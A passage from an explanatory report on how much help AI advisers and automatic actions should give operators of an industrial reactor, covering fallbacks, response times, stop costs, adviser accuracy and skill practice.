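Stopping an AI can also cause problems. A packaging line is usually safe once it stops, but a reactor continues to need cooling. Each AI function therefore needs a defined fallback for when someone stops it. CISA and its partners suggest ordinary automation or manual control. At a reactor, the conventional temperature control loop should take over first, because an operator who has just lost confidence in the AI is already busy. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop may only supplement other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot use it to justify omitting them.

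Reducing stress to a minimum also conflicts somewhat with keeping people in practice, since manual control is harder work. ISO 10075 eases this conflict because it treats too little load as a fault as well. A plant can schedule manual practice for quiet periods, when the extra load does the least harm.

### Six questions for choosing the amount of help

None of these rules specifies which of the six forms of help a plant should choose. The experiments and accidents suggest six questions that narrow the choice: how much time there is to act, how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, how reliable the aid is, how quickly someone can check it, how experienced the user is, and how people will keep their skills. Nobody has tested these questions together as a procedure, so a plant should treat the result as a first design to try on a simulator.

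**Time to act.** Suppose the reactor's water valve is fully open, but the clogged strainer lets through only 90% of the cooling needed at 80 °C. Without any cooling, the reaction would heat the tank by 1 °C a minute. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, and cooling is proportional to the difference between the tank and the 20 °C water, then at temperature T the tank warms by this many degrees a minute:

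2^((T − 80)/10) − 0.9 × (T − 20)/60

That is 0.1 degrees a minute at 80 °C and 2.8 at 100 °C. Adding up the time for each small rise gives:

| Rise in temperature | Time |
|---|---|
| 80 to 85 °C, where the alarm sounds | 23 min |
| 85 to 90 °C | 7.7 min |
| 90 to 95 °C | 4.0 min |
| 95 to 100 °C, where the shutdown system acts | 2.3 min |

The alarm leaves the operator 14 minutes, but by the time it sounds, the mildest remedy is no longer enough. Chilled water at 5 °C, flowing at the same reduced rate, could stop the temperature rise only up to about 82 °C, which the tank passes roughly ten minutes before the alarm. After that, the operator also has to stop the feed.

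If people need longer than the process allows, the action has to be automatic. Bainbridge had already argued for automatic responses to very fast failures. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with AI advice took 107 seconds on average to switch a valve to manual, and those without it took 276 seconds. At 95 °C the reactor operator has about 138 seconds, so a response would barely be in time with the advice and too late without it. The participants were students working on a different plant, so the reactor's own crews would need to be timed on a simulator.

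**Cost of a wrong action.** An automatic stop sometimes acts needlessly, for example because of a faulty sensor. Let p be the share of stops that are genuine, m the chance that an operator would miss a genuine one, L the loss if that happens, and B the cost of a needless stop. If operators never stop the feed needlessly themselves, the automatic stop pays when

p × m × L > (1 − p) × B

With m = 5%, L = €2 million and B = €20,000 for a spoiled batch, an automatic stop pays if more than one in six activations is genuine. A plant should still aim for far fewer false stops, because staff may bypass a device that keeps spoiling batches. The Toledo case supports this step, since reviewers there had rejected an automatic stop that would have kept the tower from overflowing. No experiment has tested the rule.

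Switching to chilled water costs little and is easy to reverse, so software could do it without the operator's consent. But the switch would then hide the clogged strainer, as the temperature loop did, so the software must display the switch and the reason for it next to the valve reading.

The plant needs the adviser's accuracy on the plant's own equipment, not the supplier's average. If the adviser has diagnosed 38 of 40 past cooling faults correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 99%. At the lower end, it would be wrong about one time in six, which is good enough for a suggestion but not for an action that could spoil a batch. In the checking experiments, the aid's accuracy determined whether a person improved or worsened the result. CISA and its partners advise setting a threshold for switching the AI off, but this advice rests on expert consensus alone.

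**Speed of checking.** At Siemens, a heatmap that workers could check at a glance improved their accuracy. For the reactor, the equivalent is to show each diagnosis with the readings that support it. At least one of these readings, such as the pressure drop across the strainer, should come from a sensor the adviser did not use. Otherwise, a faulty flow meter would mislead both the adviser and the operator. If the operator cannot check a recommendation in the time available, the plant should either omit it or turn it into a tested automatic action.

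These four answers suggest the following design:

| State of the reactor | Help | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Valve above 55%, tank at 80 °C | Alarm on the valve opening, then a diagnosis with its readings | Finds the cause and sends someone to the strainer |
| Valve fully open, tank below 82 °C | Software proposes chilled water, and switches by itself after five minutes without an answer | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
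| Tank at 85 °C | Software prepares to stop the feed | Confirms, or keeps the feed running |
| Tank at 100 °C | Shutdown system stops the feed | Checks afterwards that it worked |

The five-minute wait in the second row needs testing with crews. In the NRC's experiment, software that went ahead unless the operator objected sometimes increased workload and time pressure. Five minutes may be long enough to avoid this. A hazard study would also have to confirm that 100 °C is low enough for the shutdown, because the material already in the tank keeps reacting after the feed stops.

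The way a system presents its diagnosis could depend on the operator's experience. A new operator could see the diagnosis at once, with an explanation of how the readings fit together. An experienced operator could see the alarm and the readings first and open the diagnosis on request. The assembly studies support giving less guidance as people learn, but they measured manual work, so applying them to control rooms requires judgement. The alarms and automatic actions should stay the same for everyone, because even an expert may be looking at another screen.

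**Maintaining skill.** The Berlin students who had used the acting aid were weak at manual control, which supports practising whatever the software normally does. So far, only expert opinion addresses how often to practise. Sauer and colleagues found little general loss of skill after eight months, but they tested only a small group. The reactor's crews could start with a simulator session every six months, with the adviser switched off and an unannounced fault in the cooling. If they take longer to recover from the fault from one session to the next, the plant should shorten the interval.
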